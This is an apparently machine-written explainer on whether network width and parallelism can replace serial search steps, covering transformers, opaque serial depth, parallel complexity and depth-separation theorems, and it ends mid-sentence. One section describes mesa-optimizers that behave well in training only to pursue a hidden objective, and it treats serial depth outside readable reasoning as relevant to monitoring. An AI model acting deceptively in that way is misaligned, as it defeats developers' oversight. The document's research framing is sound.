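# Can network width and parallelism replace serial search steps?

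## Width, depth and search in one pass through a network

An artificial neural network passes an input through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by numbers fixed in training (the parameters, or weights), applies a simple non-linear rule, and passes the result to the next layer. One run from input to output is a forward pass. The network's depth is the number of layers a signal goes through in sequence, and its width is how much each layer does in parallel. Everything inside a layer can happen more or less at once, but layer ten cannot start before layer nine has finished, even with extra hardware. Planning seems to require sequential steps, since what a chess player should consider for the third move depends on what the first two have done to the board. A network with few layers might therefore plan poorly however wide it is, or it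 might make up for the missing steps by examining many plans in parallel.

### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any point the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of these models, still uses these terms.

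A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: an attention head gives each position up to and including its own a weight, mixes what it reads there in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream at its own position. A layer contains many heads working in parallel, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, likens to several simultaneous reads from memory. The feedforward block, often called the MLP, then works on each position separately, with no access to the others. If *H* stands for all the residual streams as they enter a layer, the layer computes

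*U* = *H* + attention(*H*), and then *H*′ = *U* + feedforward(*U*),

and *H*′ enters the next layer.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 such layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. A feedforward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the stream becomes crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions available to carry their results by a hundred to one. A wider stream therefore has more room to keep intermediate results apart, which any search needs.

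Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 10 at the fortieth token can use what layers 1 to 9 computed at the twelfth token, but not what layer 11 computed there, so the longest chain of dependent layers is the same for a short text and a long one. A later layer can influence an earlier one only through the token that the model writes, which the next forward pass takes as input, as Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

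### Adding parallel work and adding steps

Designers can add parallel work in four ways. They can use larger vectors, usually with larger feedforward blocks, to give each position more room for information and more neurons. They can add attention heads, which let a position read from more places at once. In sparse expert models, they can add experts, which are parallel feedforward blocks within a layer, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Extra experts increase how much the model can store, but the model uses only the parameters in the chosen experts, called active parameters, on a given token. Finally, they can add token positions, which give the model more residual streams even if the tokens are filler without useful content.

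The model applies the same weights at every token position, so a search can evaluate 81 candidates at 81 positions with one copy of the evaluating machinery. To evaluate them all at a single position, a layer needs 81 copies in its weights.

A model can gain serial steps from more layers, from looping (running the same layers several times) or from written reasoning, the intermediate tokens it produces before its answer. A thousand reasoning tokens give a 96-layer model up to 96,000 layers of computation in sequence, though after every 96 layers the only new information it can pass back to the first layer is a token. People can read these tokens but cannot directly read the residual stream, so *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do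 without a readable intermediate step.

Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from 2026, gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

number of layers × (4 log₂ of the vector size + log₂ of the text length + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. The formula counts elementary operations that combine two numbers into one, and adding up *n* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *n* rounds, which is how width gets in at all. For 96 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 8,192 tokens, the formula gives 7,872. Doubling the vector size raises that to 8,256, about 5 percent more. Doubling the layers doubles it.

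Developers have an economic reason to prefer width. Shah pointed out that the chips that train these models are powerful because they do many calculations at once, and that training is efficient because the model can process all the positions of a text together. He therefore expects the opaque serial depth produced by this kind of training to stay small. Redwood Research likewise found that openly published models have gained little depth in recent years.

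### Search, and a tree with 81 leaves

Search here means generating candidate plans or answers, evaluating them and choosing among them. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, add that the familiar search algorithms use each round of evaluations to decide where to look next. They also suggest measuring the work in bits, so that a process that narrows 2^N candidates to a single solution has done N bits of optimization.

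A planner might have to make four decisions in a row, with three options each time. The possibilities form a tree with 3 branches at the first level, then 9, 27 and 81. Each of the 81 leaves is a complete plan, and picking the best one is about 6.3 bits of optimization.

A network could search this tree one level per layer. Layer 1 computes the three states that can follow the first decision, layer 2 computes the nine that can follow the second, and so on, until layer 4 holds all 81 end states in its search frontier (the set of states reached but not yet expanded). Another layer scores them, and the network picks the state with the highest score. In all, the network applies the rule for how a decision changes the state 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 times, and its widest layer has to hold 81 states.

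Alternatively, the network could have 81 evaluators side by side in one layer, one for each plan, and then compare their scores. That one layer replaces five. The scores can be compared easily in either of two ways. A knockout tournament between pairs takes seven rounds, while a wide enough network can make all 3,240 pairwise comparisons at once and then pick the plan that won all 80 of its comparisons.

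The evaluators are the demanding part, because each must compute the value of a four-decision plan from the starting situation within one layer. This is easy if the input lists a number for every branch and a plan's value is the sum of the four numbers on its path, since one layer can add all four. But if each decision changes what the next one does, as moves on a chessboard do, an evaluator must either work through the decisions in order, which takes multiple steps, or have the answer in its weights from training, which takes storage for every situation that might come up.

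The level-by-level search also needs room for 81 states, so its extra layers save no width unless the network prunes. If it scores the situations at every level and keeps only the best three, it examines 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 30 situations, never more than nine at once, but it may discard an early decision whose benefit appears only later. With twenty levels in the tree, the side-by-side design needs about 3.5 billion evaluators, while the pruning search examines 174 situations but needs at least twenty layers.

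A trained network need not use either design. NicholasKees and janus observe that people rarely list plans and score them one by one. A chess player who spots a threat immediately discards every plan that doesn't address it, and a master remembers a familiar group of pawns as one unit. These shortcuts shrink the tree before any search begins, so a given problem requires less width and depth. They also make a learned search hard to recognize from outside, because the candidates inside the network may be threats or constraints rather than moves.

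### Why the question arose in AI alignment

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Learned search became a concern in that field largely through Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition concerns structure rather than behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle very well. The cap runs no search, and the optimizer was the person who designed it. The procedure that trains a network is also an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights, and they call it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs an optimization process,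 towards an objective of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below").

Developers choose the score that training uses, but training selects a network for its results, and several internal objectives can produce the same results. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze-solving agent that has met only red doors. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. If the objective is wrong, an agent that searches would pursue it competently. They worry most about a capable mesa-optimizer that behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other objective.

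They expect learned search where tasks are diverse, and they illustrate this with a small model. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which calls for its own policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits of the budget, and the rest goes into ready-made responses, spread over all N situations. The optimization available in each situation is then

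(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The ready-made part shrinks as N grows, while the searching part helps in full in every environment. Within the training budget, adding search improves the total until one more bit of search requires N bits from training. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They state the assumption most relevant here in a footnote, which is that x has a maximum because the network has limited computation at run time.

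Several of the paper's other conditions bear directly on width and depth. Training's preference for compact solutions favours search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to store than the turns of one long maze. Greater model capacity makes it more likely that training can find a search algorithm. A penalty on running time discourages search, since it rewards training for working out good rules of thumb in advance. The paper also conjectures that neither the shallowest nor the smallest logic circuit for a problem can ever be a mesa-optimizer. An ability to save and recall intermediate results favours search because it gives the network more time. Widening a network while keeping its layer count fixed adds capacity but no time, so some of these conditions favour search in such a network and others count against it.

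### Opposed expectations and the evidence on them

People who expect depth to be decisive start from the fixed length of the forward pass. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, by Beren Millidge, distinguishes direct optimization, which computes each answer afresh as a tree search does, from amortised optimization, which uses many solved cases to learn a mapping straight from problems to answers. Direct optimizers usually need many iterations, and Millidge thinks a network without recurrence or branching is poorly suited to implementing a powerful one, though he says he is uncertain. NicholasKees and janus add that a transformer layer cannot pass information back to itself, so a search that uses an evaluation function at five successive layers has to learn that function five times. A 2025 online exchange titled *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking* opened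 with the complaint that language models are too wide, and the reply was that written reasoning supplies the missing steps. That may well be right, but it does not change the limit on a single forward pass.

Others expect the opposite, that width will yield search power at constant depth. One reader replied to Millidge that the space of feedforward networks is large and rich, and that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires. The idea that it must iterate may be a habit carried over from textbook graph search. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa optimization* argued that because networks can pack many features into the same vector, a sufficiently wide model might have room for a copy of its search machinery in every layer, especially if that machinery helped with many tasks. *Clarifying mesa optimization* itself takes neither side. It predicts a stack of learned heuristics with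 fragments of search among them, much as a grandmaster with one second to move relies on what they learned from years of slower analysis. On this view, extra width would improve play without adding actual search, and a test of playing strength alone could not show whether search had caused the improvement.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and hardware they require, can show that no shallow computation of feasible size solves a problem in every case, though often only if some unproved conjecture holds. Theorems about particular networks show whether suitable weights exist, but most don't show whether training finds them. Training experiments test that at small scale. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025) gave small transformers a graph, a starting point and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on a path to the goal. It found that they learn to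 search when the training examples have the right distribution.

Researchers can learn which algorithm a trained model uses by dissecting it, but they have to intervene on the model, not just find correlations. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe that seems to read "king safety" from a chess network but may be detecting the number of pieces on the board. Researchers can study look-ahead more directly in planning and game-playing networks, where the right move is known. Measurements on large language models cover the systems people worry about, but these models differ in many ways besides width and depth, and companies often keep their designs secret.

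An early measurement of this last kind is hard to interpret. In *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs*, meemi and Olli Järviniemi wrote that the number of serial steps at one token position has a known bound, but nobody knows in advance how much parallel work fits there. They trained GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to apply a given function to a number several times over and answer in a single token. It managed up to about six applications, with falling accuracy. When they asked for the sum of two such results, with two different functions applied just twice each, it failed, even after they made the functions much smaller. Taken at face value, this means the model could do one longer chain but not two short chains in parallel. But a commenter suspected that OpenAI's training service adjusted the model too lightly to teach it a new skill, and meemi and Järviniemi lacked the hardware to repeat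 the test properly on an open model.

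## What the theory of parallel computation says about search

### Work and span

Computer scientists describe a parallel computation with two numbers. Its work, *W*, is the total number of operations. Its span, *S*, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. *P* processors finish at most *P* operations per step, so the running time is at least *W*/*P*. It is also at least *S*, because extra processors do not shorten the chain.

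A simple scheduling rule comes close to both limits. If no processor sits idle while an operation is ready, then, as lecture notes from NYU state, the running time satisfies

*T*(*P*) ≤ *W*/*P* + *S*.

Course notes from San José State University trace this bound to a 1974 result by Richard Brent, and slides from MIT prove it by counting steps. When at least *P* operations are ready, every processor works, which can happen in at most *W*/*P* steps. When fewer are ready, the processors finish all of them and shorten the longest remaining chain by one, which can happen in at most *S* steps. The total is at most twice the best possible time.

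The tree with 81 plans shows how the bound works. The level-by-level search takes 281 operations of work, made up of 120 state changes, 81 scorings and 80 knockout comparisons. Its span is 12 steps, made up of 4 levels, 1 scoring step and 7 knockout rounds. One processor needs 281 steps, ten processors need between 29 and 40, and a million processors still need 12.

In a network, width corresponds roughly to *P* and depth to *T*. The match is loose, since a single neuron can add up thousands of inputs at once, but it lets us ask more precisely whether a given search problem has an algorithm with a short span and a feasible amount of work. Some problems do, some have a short-span algorithm only with an enormous amount of work, and some seem to have no feasible short-span algorithm.

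### Independent candidates

Parallel work can entirely replace serial search steps when each candidate can be checked independently. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that make every clause in a logical formula true. A clause is a condition such as "A or not B or C". With *n* variables there are 2^*n* possible assignments. A circuit's first layer can evaluate every clause under every assignment, its second can check which assignments satisfy all the clauses, and its third can check whether any assignment passed. Three layers are enough for any *n*, but the circuit needs a parallel checker for each assignment, which means about a billion checkers for 30 variables and about 10^30 for 100.

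The same goes for scoring whole plans side by side, where every further decision multiplies the width by the number of options.

Nobody has proved that SAT requires this much computation, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and SAT is among the hardest of them. If P equals NP, some efficient algorithm finds satisfying assignments without trying them all. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. He believes that P and NP differ and doesn't expect to live to see a proof. Scott Aaronson,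 another complexity theorist, wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he was 96 percent confident that they differ. Even a proof that they are equal might not help a shallow network, because the efficient algorithm could require many steps in sequence.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that solving SAT with three variables per clause takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the new algorithm grows like *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is slightly slower than *n*. The algorithm does not improve on the best method for the travelling salesman problem, which still takes roughly 2^*n* steps. Trying every candidate in parallel therefore requires exponential width, and a cleverer method can sometimes need less,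 though not yet much less.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a lower bound for computing the permanent, a problem that resembles a search. The permanent of an *n* × *n* table of numbers is a sum of products, with one product for each of the *n*! ways of matching rows to columns. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that a circuit that only adds and multiplies needs at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations to compute the permanent, for some constant *c*. This number eventually exceeds every polynomial in *n*. The bound holds for circuits of any depth, but it does not cover circuits made of logic gates, which may be more powerful.

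### What adaptive steps save

Trying everything at once also wastes work, since a search that gets some results early can skip most of the remaining candidates. Suppose the task is to find one number in a sorted list of 999,999. Each probe compares the target with one entry and shows which side of that entry the target is on. If a search makes *k* evenly spaced probes at once in each round, every round divides the remaining entries into *k* + 1 parts and rules out all but one. In *r* rounds, the search can therefore handle a list of (*k* + 1)^*r* − 1 entries, and no other spacing guarantees more.

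| Probes per round | Rounds needed | Probes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

Nine probes per round cut the search from 20 rounds to 6. But each further halving of the rounds requires squaring *k* + 1, and going from two rounds to one takes a thousand times as many probes per round. The best designs for this problem combine moderate width with a few adaptive rounds.

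Game-playing programs avoid work in a similar way with alpha-beta pruning. If a game has 30 legal moves at every turn, a program that looks two moves ahead, one for each side, faces 900 final positions. Suppose the program checks all 30 replies to its best move and finds that the move leads at worst to an even position. If it then finds a reply to another move that leaves it worse than even, it can drop that move without checking the remaining replies. If the program always examines its best move first, and the refuting reply first for every other move, it needs to examine only 59 positions, 30 for the best move and one for each of the other 29.

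With 30 moves per turn, a tree six moves deep has 729 million final positions. Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering evaluates only 53,999 of them. For *b* moves per turn and an even depth *d*, it evaluates 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 positions, roughly the square root of the full *b*^*d*, so the same number of evaluations lets the program look about twice as far ahead. A network that evaluates final positions in one parallel step, without knowing which moves are good, has to evaluate all 729 million.

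A program that started with the correct move order could list the 53,999 positions in advance and evaluate them in parallel. So the saving comes partly from knowledge of the move order. Serial steps are necessary because real move orderings are partly wrong, and a program finds the errors only as it searches.

### Shortcuts by repeated doubling

Some searches that look sequential have a much shorter span than the obvious method suggests. One example is checking whether any path leads from one node to another in a graph of 1,000 nodes. A step-by-step search extends its frontier by one edge per round, so it may take 999 rounds if the graph is a single chain.

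Repeated doubling takes ten rounds. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every pair of nodes. It first marks each pair connected by an edge and each node paired with itself. In every round, it checks each pair (*u*, *v*) and marks it if, for some midpoint *w*, both (*u*, *w*) and (*w*, *v*) are already marked. After one round the table covers all paths of up to two edges, after two rounds four edges, and after ten rounds 1,024 edges, which is more than any path in this graph needs.

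Each round of doubling checks a thousand possible midpoints for each of a million pairs. That is a billion checks per round, or ten billion over ten rounds. The step-by-step search looks at each edge once, so it examines at most about a million edges, and only 999 on the chain. On the chain, doubling removes 99 percent of the rounds but takes about ten million times the work. Merging a thousand results in pairs would also add ten steps to each round, though a single neuron can merge them all in one step.

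One round of doubling amounts to squaring a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, so faster matrix multiplication would reduce the work. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ operations, or a billion for *n* = 1,000. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25, which gives 5.6 million, but this leaves out constant factors, which may be very large. In November it proved that no circuit built from the four arithmetic operations can achieve a lower exponent. Bill Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that this lower bound does not extend to Boolean circuits. Even *n*^2.25 grows faster than *n*², the maximum number of edges a step-by-step search reads.

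Doubling works because two half-paths that meet at a midpoint form a full path, whatever route each half takes. If the table stores distances and the algorithm picks the midpoint with the smallest total, it also finds shortest routes. Planning on a known map therefore needs few serial steps. But the table needs an entry for every pair of states. This is practical for a subway map but infeasible for a puzzle with 50 switches, which has about 10^15 states and 10^30 pairs.

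A more general way to reduce depth exists for circuits that add and multiply. Computational Complexity notes that if such a circuit has polynomial size and computes a polynomial of moderate degree, an equivalent circuit exists with a depth of only about (log *n*)². Nobody has found such a conversion for logic circuits in general, and search involves comparing and choosing as well as adding and multiplying.

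### Problems thought to be inherently serial

Complexity theorists use the class NC for problems with good parallel algorithms. A problem is in NC if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in time bounded by a fixed power of log *n*. Reachability is in NC because of doubling. Everything in NC is also in P, since one processor can do the work of polynomially many in polynomial time. Most researchers believe P contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it.

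Among problems in P, the P-complete problems are the least likely to have fast parallel algorithms. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel algorithm for one P-complete problem would therefore give fast parallel algorithms for all of P. The best-known example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates given the values on its input wires. It is easy to evaluate the gates in order, but hard to find the output without working through them that way.

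Planning under uncertainty is also P-complete. In a Markov decision process, a planner chooses an action in each state, and each action has a cost and leads to the next state with known probabilities. A policy specifies an action for every situation. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that computing an optimal policy is P-complete, whether the process stops after a fixed number of decisions or runs forever. They also proved that the problem is in NC when every action has only one possible outcome.

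A circuit of AND and OR gates can be turned into a planning problem in which each gate is a state. The planner starts at the output gate and moves back towards the inputs. At an OR gate the planner chooses which incoming wire to follow, and at an AND gate a coin toss determines the wire. Reaching a false input carries a penalty of 1, and reaching a true input carries none. The planner can keep the expected penalty at zero exactly when the circuit's output is true. A fast parallel planner could therefore also evaluate circuits quickly in parallel.

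The construction also shows that doubling breaks down when choices and random outcomes alternate. Doubling works when outcomes are certain, because a plan is then a path and two half-paths can be joined. It also works when outcomes are random but the policy is fixed, because expected costs are then sums of products, which doubling can combine. When choices and random outcomes alternate, the best action now depends on averages over the best actions later, and nobody knows a quick way to summarize a hundred such steps without going through them. The usual method works backwards from the last decision and handles all the states in parallel at each stage, so its span grows with the number of decisions. A network with a layer or two for each decision could run this method, but a much shallower network would need a shortcut that probably doesn't exist.

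The word "probably" is needed because the conjecture that NC and P differ was still unproved in late November 2026. Fortnow wrote in his post on the permanent that the new proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, described in *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), showed that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, but those problems were already known to be in NC. Circuit theorists still cannot prove much weaker results. *Sumset Structure in Local Computation* (2026) lists among the field's "unconquered frontiers" a proof that some explicit function needs more than a linear number of gates in circuits of logarithmic depth.

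### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to machine learning in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They propose that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision making, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. In their Sudoku example, many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, because a solver can fill in many of their blanks independently.

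Liu and colleagues formally define a problem as parallel if it can be solved by circuits of polynomial width whose depth is at most a fixed power of log *n*, with majority gates as well as AND, OR and NOT. They call all other problems inherently serial. The majority gates make the circuits more like neural networks, but the class of parallel problems is still the same as NC. Liu and colleagues assume that NC differs from P, and they conjecture that four families of problems are inherently serial: cellular automata, the mechanics of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions.

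The support varies from family to family. It is strong for cellular automata such as Rule 110, a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, though only eight simple rules define it. For mathematics, the argument is mostly an analogy. A grade-school word problem resembles an arithmetic version of the circuit value problem because it is a graph of calculations that depend on one another. But P-completeness concerns how difficulty grows as problems get longer, so an eight-step word problem may still fit easily into a 96-layer network.

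The 1987 result concerned computing a policy from a description of the decision process. Liu and colleagues' theorem on sequential decisions shows that in some processes, merely carrying out a good policy is inherently serial, even if the policy only has to be approximately optimal. However, they constructed these processes for the proof, and the theorem does not show how many practical tasks resemble them.

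They also argue that learning a policy by trial and error is serial. To get an unbiased estimate of how well a policy does, a learner needs the state at every step, and each state depends on the one before. Running many trials in parallel reduces the noise in the estimate but doesn't shorten any trial. A learner could instead guess whole trajectories and check all their steps in parallel, but the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory.

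A process can take many steps and still do little serial computation. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, begin with random noise and clean it up over many passes through the same network. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model whose network has constant depth can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve, even with infinitely many passes. The passes converge so quickly that a fixed number of them gives nearly the same result. The theorem assumes that the network is well trained and that the space of answers does not grow more complex with the problem.

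The paper also cites an experiment in which language models answered mathematical questions with a fixed token budget. One long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter ones. This fits the hypothesis, but voting is a weak way to use parallel work because the attempts never share partial results.

Liu and colleagues state two limits on their arguments that matter for search. The arguments concern the worst case, so a parallel algorithm may still handle most instances that arise in practice. An approximate parallel solution may also be accurate enough to use, even though it would fail in the processes they constructed. For example, they suggest that a planner can look just a few steps ahead and estimate what follows. They add that for problems outside P, the total amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than its serial part. If P and NP differ, these problems include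 satisfiability and similar searches through independent candidates.

### Lookup tables

One objection to the idea of inherently serial problems is that a wide enough network can store the answer to every possible input. One layer contains a detector for each input and the next outputs the stored answer, so no serial computation remains. Similarly, the universal approximation theorem shows that a three-layer network of unlimited width can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

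The objection is correct, which is why the definitions of NC and of inherently serial problems limit size as well as depth. A table for *n* yes-or-no inputs has 2^*n* entries. With 40 inputs, that is 1.1 trillion entries, more than the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model. With 300 inputs, the table would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

The cellular automaton Rule 110 shows how many steps a lookup table of feasible size can replace. A cell's value after *k* steps depends on 2*k* + 1 cells in the starting row, so a table that jumps *k* steps ahead needs 2^(2*k* + 1) entries. One step takes 8 entries, five steps take 2,048, and ten steps take about 2.1 million. Each additional step makes the table four times as large, and a trillion entries are enough for only 19 steps. A network could apply the ten-step table repeatedly to cover 1,000 steps in 100 rounds.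 A feasible amount of storage can therefore remove a fixed share of the serial steps, but not nearly all of them.

A large table is even harder to build if a network has to learn it. If the entries follow no pattern that a shallow network can express, training has to supply them one by one, and Liu and colleagues point out that exponentially many weights require exponentially many examples. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that, under standard conjectures, planners that see only part of the state cannot in general have an optimal policy that is both compact and quick to run, even if the policy's designer has exponential time to prepare it.

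But a table can be useful without being complete. Chess programs have long stored openings because games begin in the same position and often repeat the same early moves. A trained network can do something similar with patterns that recur in its training data, so it can respond to a familiar situation in a few layers even if the general problem is P-complete. It will tend to fail when the situation is new and the right answer depends on a long chain of consequences.

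## Depth-separation theorems for feedforward networks

The argument that planning under uncertainty needs many serial steps depends on the conjecture that NC and P differ. Depth-separation theorems show, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that a deep network of modest width can compute some other functions that a shallower network can compute only if it is far wider, usually with exponentially many neurons.

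The theorems in this section are about plain feedforward networks, though attention-based networks have separations too. The non-linear rule in these feedforward networks is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, *z*), where *z* is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. The layers of neurons between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Most of these papers count it as a layer too, so their depth-3 networks have two hidden layers.

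### Telgarsky's sawtooth

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave a proof that needs little more than counting. It starts from the tent map, a function of one number between 0 and 1:

*T*(*x*) = 2*x* if *x* ≤ 1/2, and *T*(*x*) = 2 − 2*x* if *x* > 1/2.

Two neurons can compute the function 2 ReLU(*x*) − 4 ReLU(*x* − 1/2). On the interval [0, 1], its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, forming one tooth with two straight pieces.

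Applying *T* twice produces two teeth. As *x* goes from 0 to 1/2, *T*(*x*) rises from 0 to 1, so *T*(*T*(*x*)) traces a whole tooth. As *x* goes from 1/2 to 1, *T*(*x*) falls from 1 to 0, and *T*(*T*(*x*)) traces a second tooth. Each further application doubles the number of teeth. After *k* applications the graph has 2^(*k* − 1) teeth and 2^*k* straight pieces, so 20 hidden layers of two neurons each produce 1,048,576 pieces.

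A shallow network needs many units to make that many pieces. Widening a layer adds terms to a sum, and the sum of two functions with *p* and *q* pieces has at most *p* + *q* pieces, because it bends only where one of them bends. Adding a layer feeds one function into another, which can give *p* × *q* pieces, because each piece of the inner function can cover the outer function's whole input range.

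Suppose every hidden layer has *w* neurons. A neuron in the first layer has two pieces, so a weighted sum of *w* of them has at most 2*w* pieces. Applying a ReLU to that sum at most doubles the count to 4*w*, and a weighted sum of *w* such neurons has at most 4*w*², or (2*w*)², pieces. By the same argument, a network with *l* hidden layers has at most (2*w*)^*l* pieces. To produce 2^20 pieces, a network needs a width of at least 524,288 with one hidden layer, 512 with two and 16 with four.

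The bound is correct but loose, and the widths actually required are about twice as large. Each neuron adds at most one bend to each straight piece of its input, so a layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most *w* + 1, not 2*w*. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) state this sharper bound, (*w* + 1)^*l*, in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The sawtooth needs only one more neuron per layer than this bound requires, since *w* neurons can produce a zigzag with *w* pieces, and *l* such layers produce *w*^*l* pieces.

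| Hidden layers | Width needed by (2*w*)^*l* | Width needed by (*w* + 1)^*l* | Width that suffices | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 512 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 32 | 128 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 40 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the second hidden layer. Searching a sorted list with several probes per round followed the same rule, in which width is raised to the power of the number of rounds.

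Telgarsky also bounded the error, because a shallow network might miss most of the teeth and still be nearly right. The sawtooth alternates between the labels 0 and 1 on 2^20 evenly spaced points. A function with *p* pieces crosses 1/2 at most 2*p* − 1 times, so it divides the points into at most 2*p* runs, each with a single label. In a run of three or more points, at least a third of those labels are wrong. To get the error below one sixth, a network needs more than 65,536 neurons with one hidden layer, more than 181 per layer with two, and more than 9 per layer with four.

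*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to other kinds of neurons, including those that take a maximum. For every *k*, some network with about 2*k*³ layers and 3*k*³ neurons computes a function that no network with at most *k* layers and 2^*k* neurons can approximate closely.

The sawtooth's steepness is one limit on what we can conclude from it. After 20 applications its slope is 2^20, so changing the input by a millionth can move the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network's complexity by the size of its weights instead of the number of neurons. By this measure, the sawtooth's complexity grows exponentially at every depth, and depth brings little or no benefit.

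The result also depends on the input format. Each point's label is the last binary digit of its number in the row, which shows whether that number is odd or even. A network that received the 20 digits on separate inputs could read off the answer with no hidden layers. The deep network uses its layers to extract that digit from a single number.

### One layer more

Telgarsky compared networks with many layers to networks with few. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, showed that a single extra layer can make as much difference. Their function takes *d* inputs and depends almost entirely on the input point's distance from the origin. A depth-3 network of width proportional to *d*^(19/4) computes it, but a depth-2 network cannot reduce its mean squared error below a certain constant unless its width grows exponentially with *d*. The result holds for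 nearly every common type of neuron and for weights of any size.

The computation is straightforward with two hidden layers. The first layer approximates the square of each input, the sum of the squares gives the squared distance, and the second layer applies a function to that sum. A network with one hidden layer can only add up functions that each vary in a single direction. If we break the shallow network's function and the target into waves, the network's frequencies lie in narrow tubes through the origin, one per neuron, while the target's frequencies spread in all directions. In high dimensions, each tube covers so little of the space that the network needs exponentially many neurons.

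The proof works only against networks with one hidden layer. For a decade afterwards, nobody had an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower one was 3 or more. In August 2026, Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved one for every pair of adjacent depths. For every *k* ≥ 2 and *d* ≥ 2, there is a function of *d* inputs that a depth-(*k* + 1) network computes with a width of order *d*⁴. Any depth-*k* network of width up to

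2^*d* / (2*d*(*k* − 1))

has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. With 50 inputs and *k* = 10, the shallower network needs more than 1.25 trillion neurons in its widest layer, while *d*⁴ is 6.25 million, times an unspecified constant. For comparison, a network that ignores its input and always outputs one half has an error of 1/12, so the narrower network can at best halve the error of a blind guess.

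Safran builds the hard functions recursively, starting with a single tent, which no straight line fits well. To make a function that is hard for the next depth, he places 2^*d* copies of the previous hard function in small cubes near the corners of a *d*-dimensional cube. He shifts the corners slightly so that no flat cut touches more than *d* of the small cubes. The deeper network uses its extra layer to map all the small cubes onto the same region, so the remaining layers need to compute only one copy.

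A narrow network that lacks the extra layer cannot do this. Each neuron in its first hidden layer bends along one flat cut, so *w* neurons can bend inside at most *wd* of the 2^*d* cubes. Inside all the others the first layer is linear and merges with the second, which leaves a network with one layer fewer facing the previous hard function. Repeating the argument down to the single tent gives an error of at least

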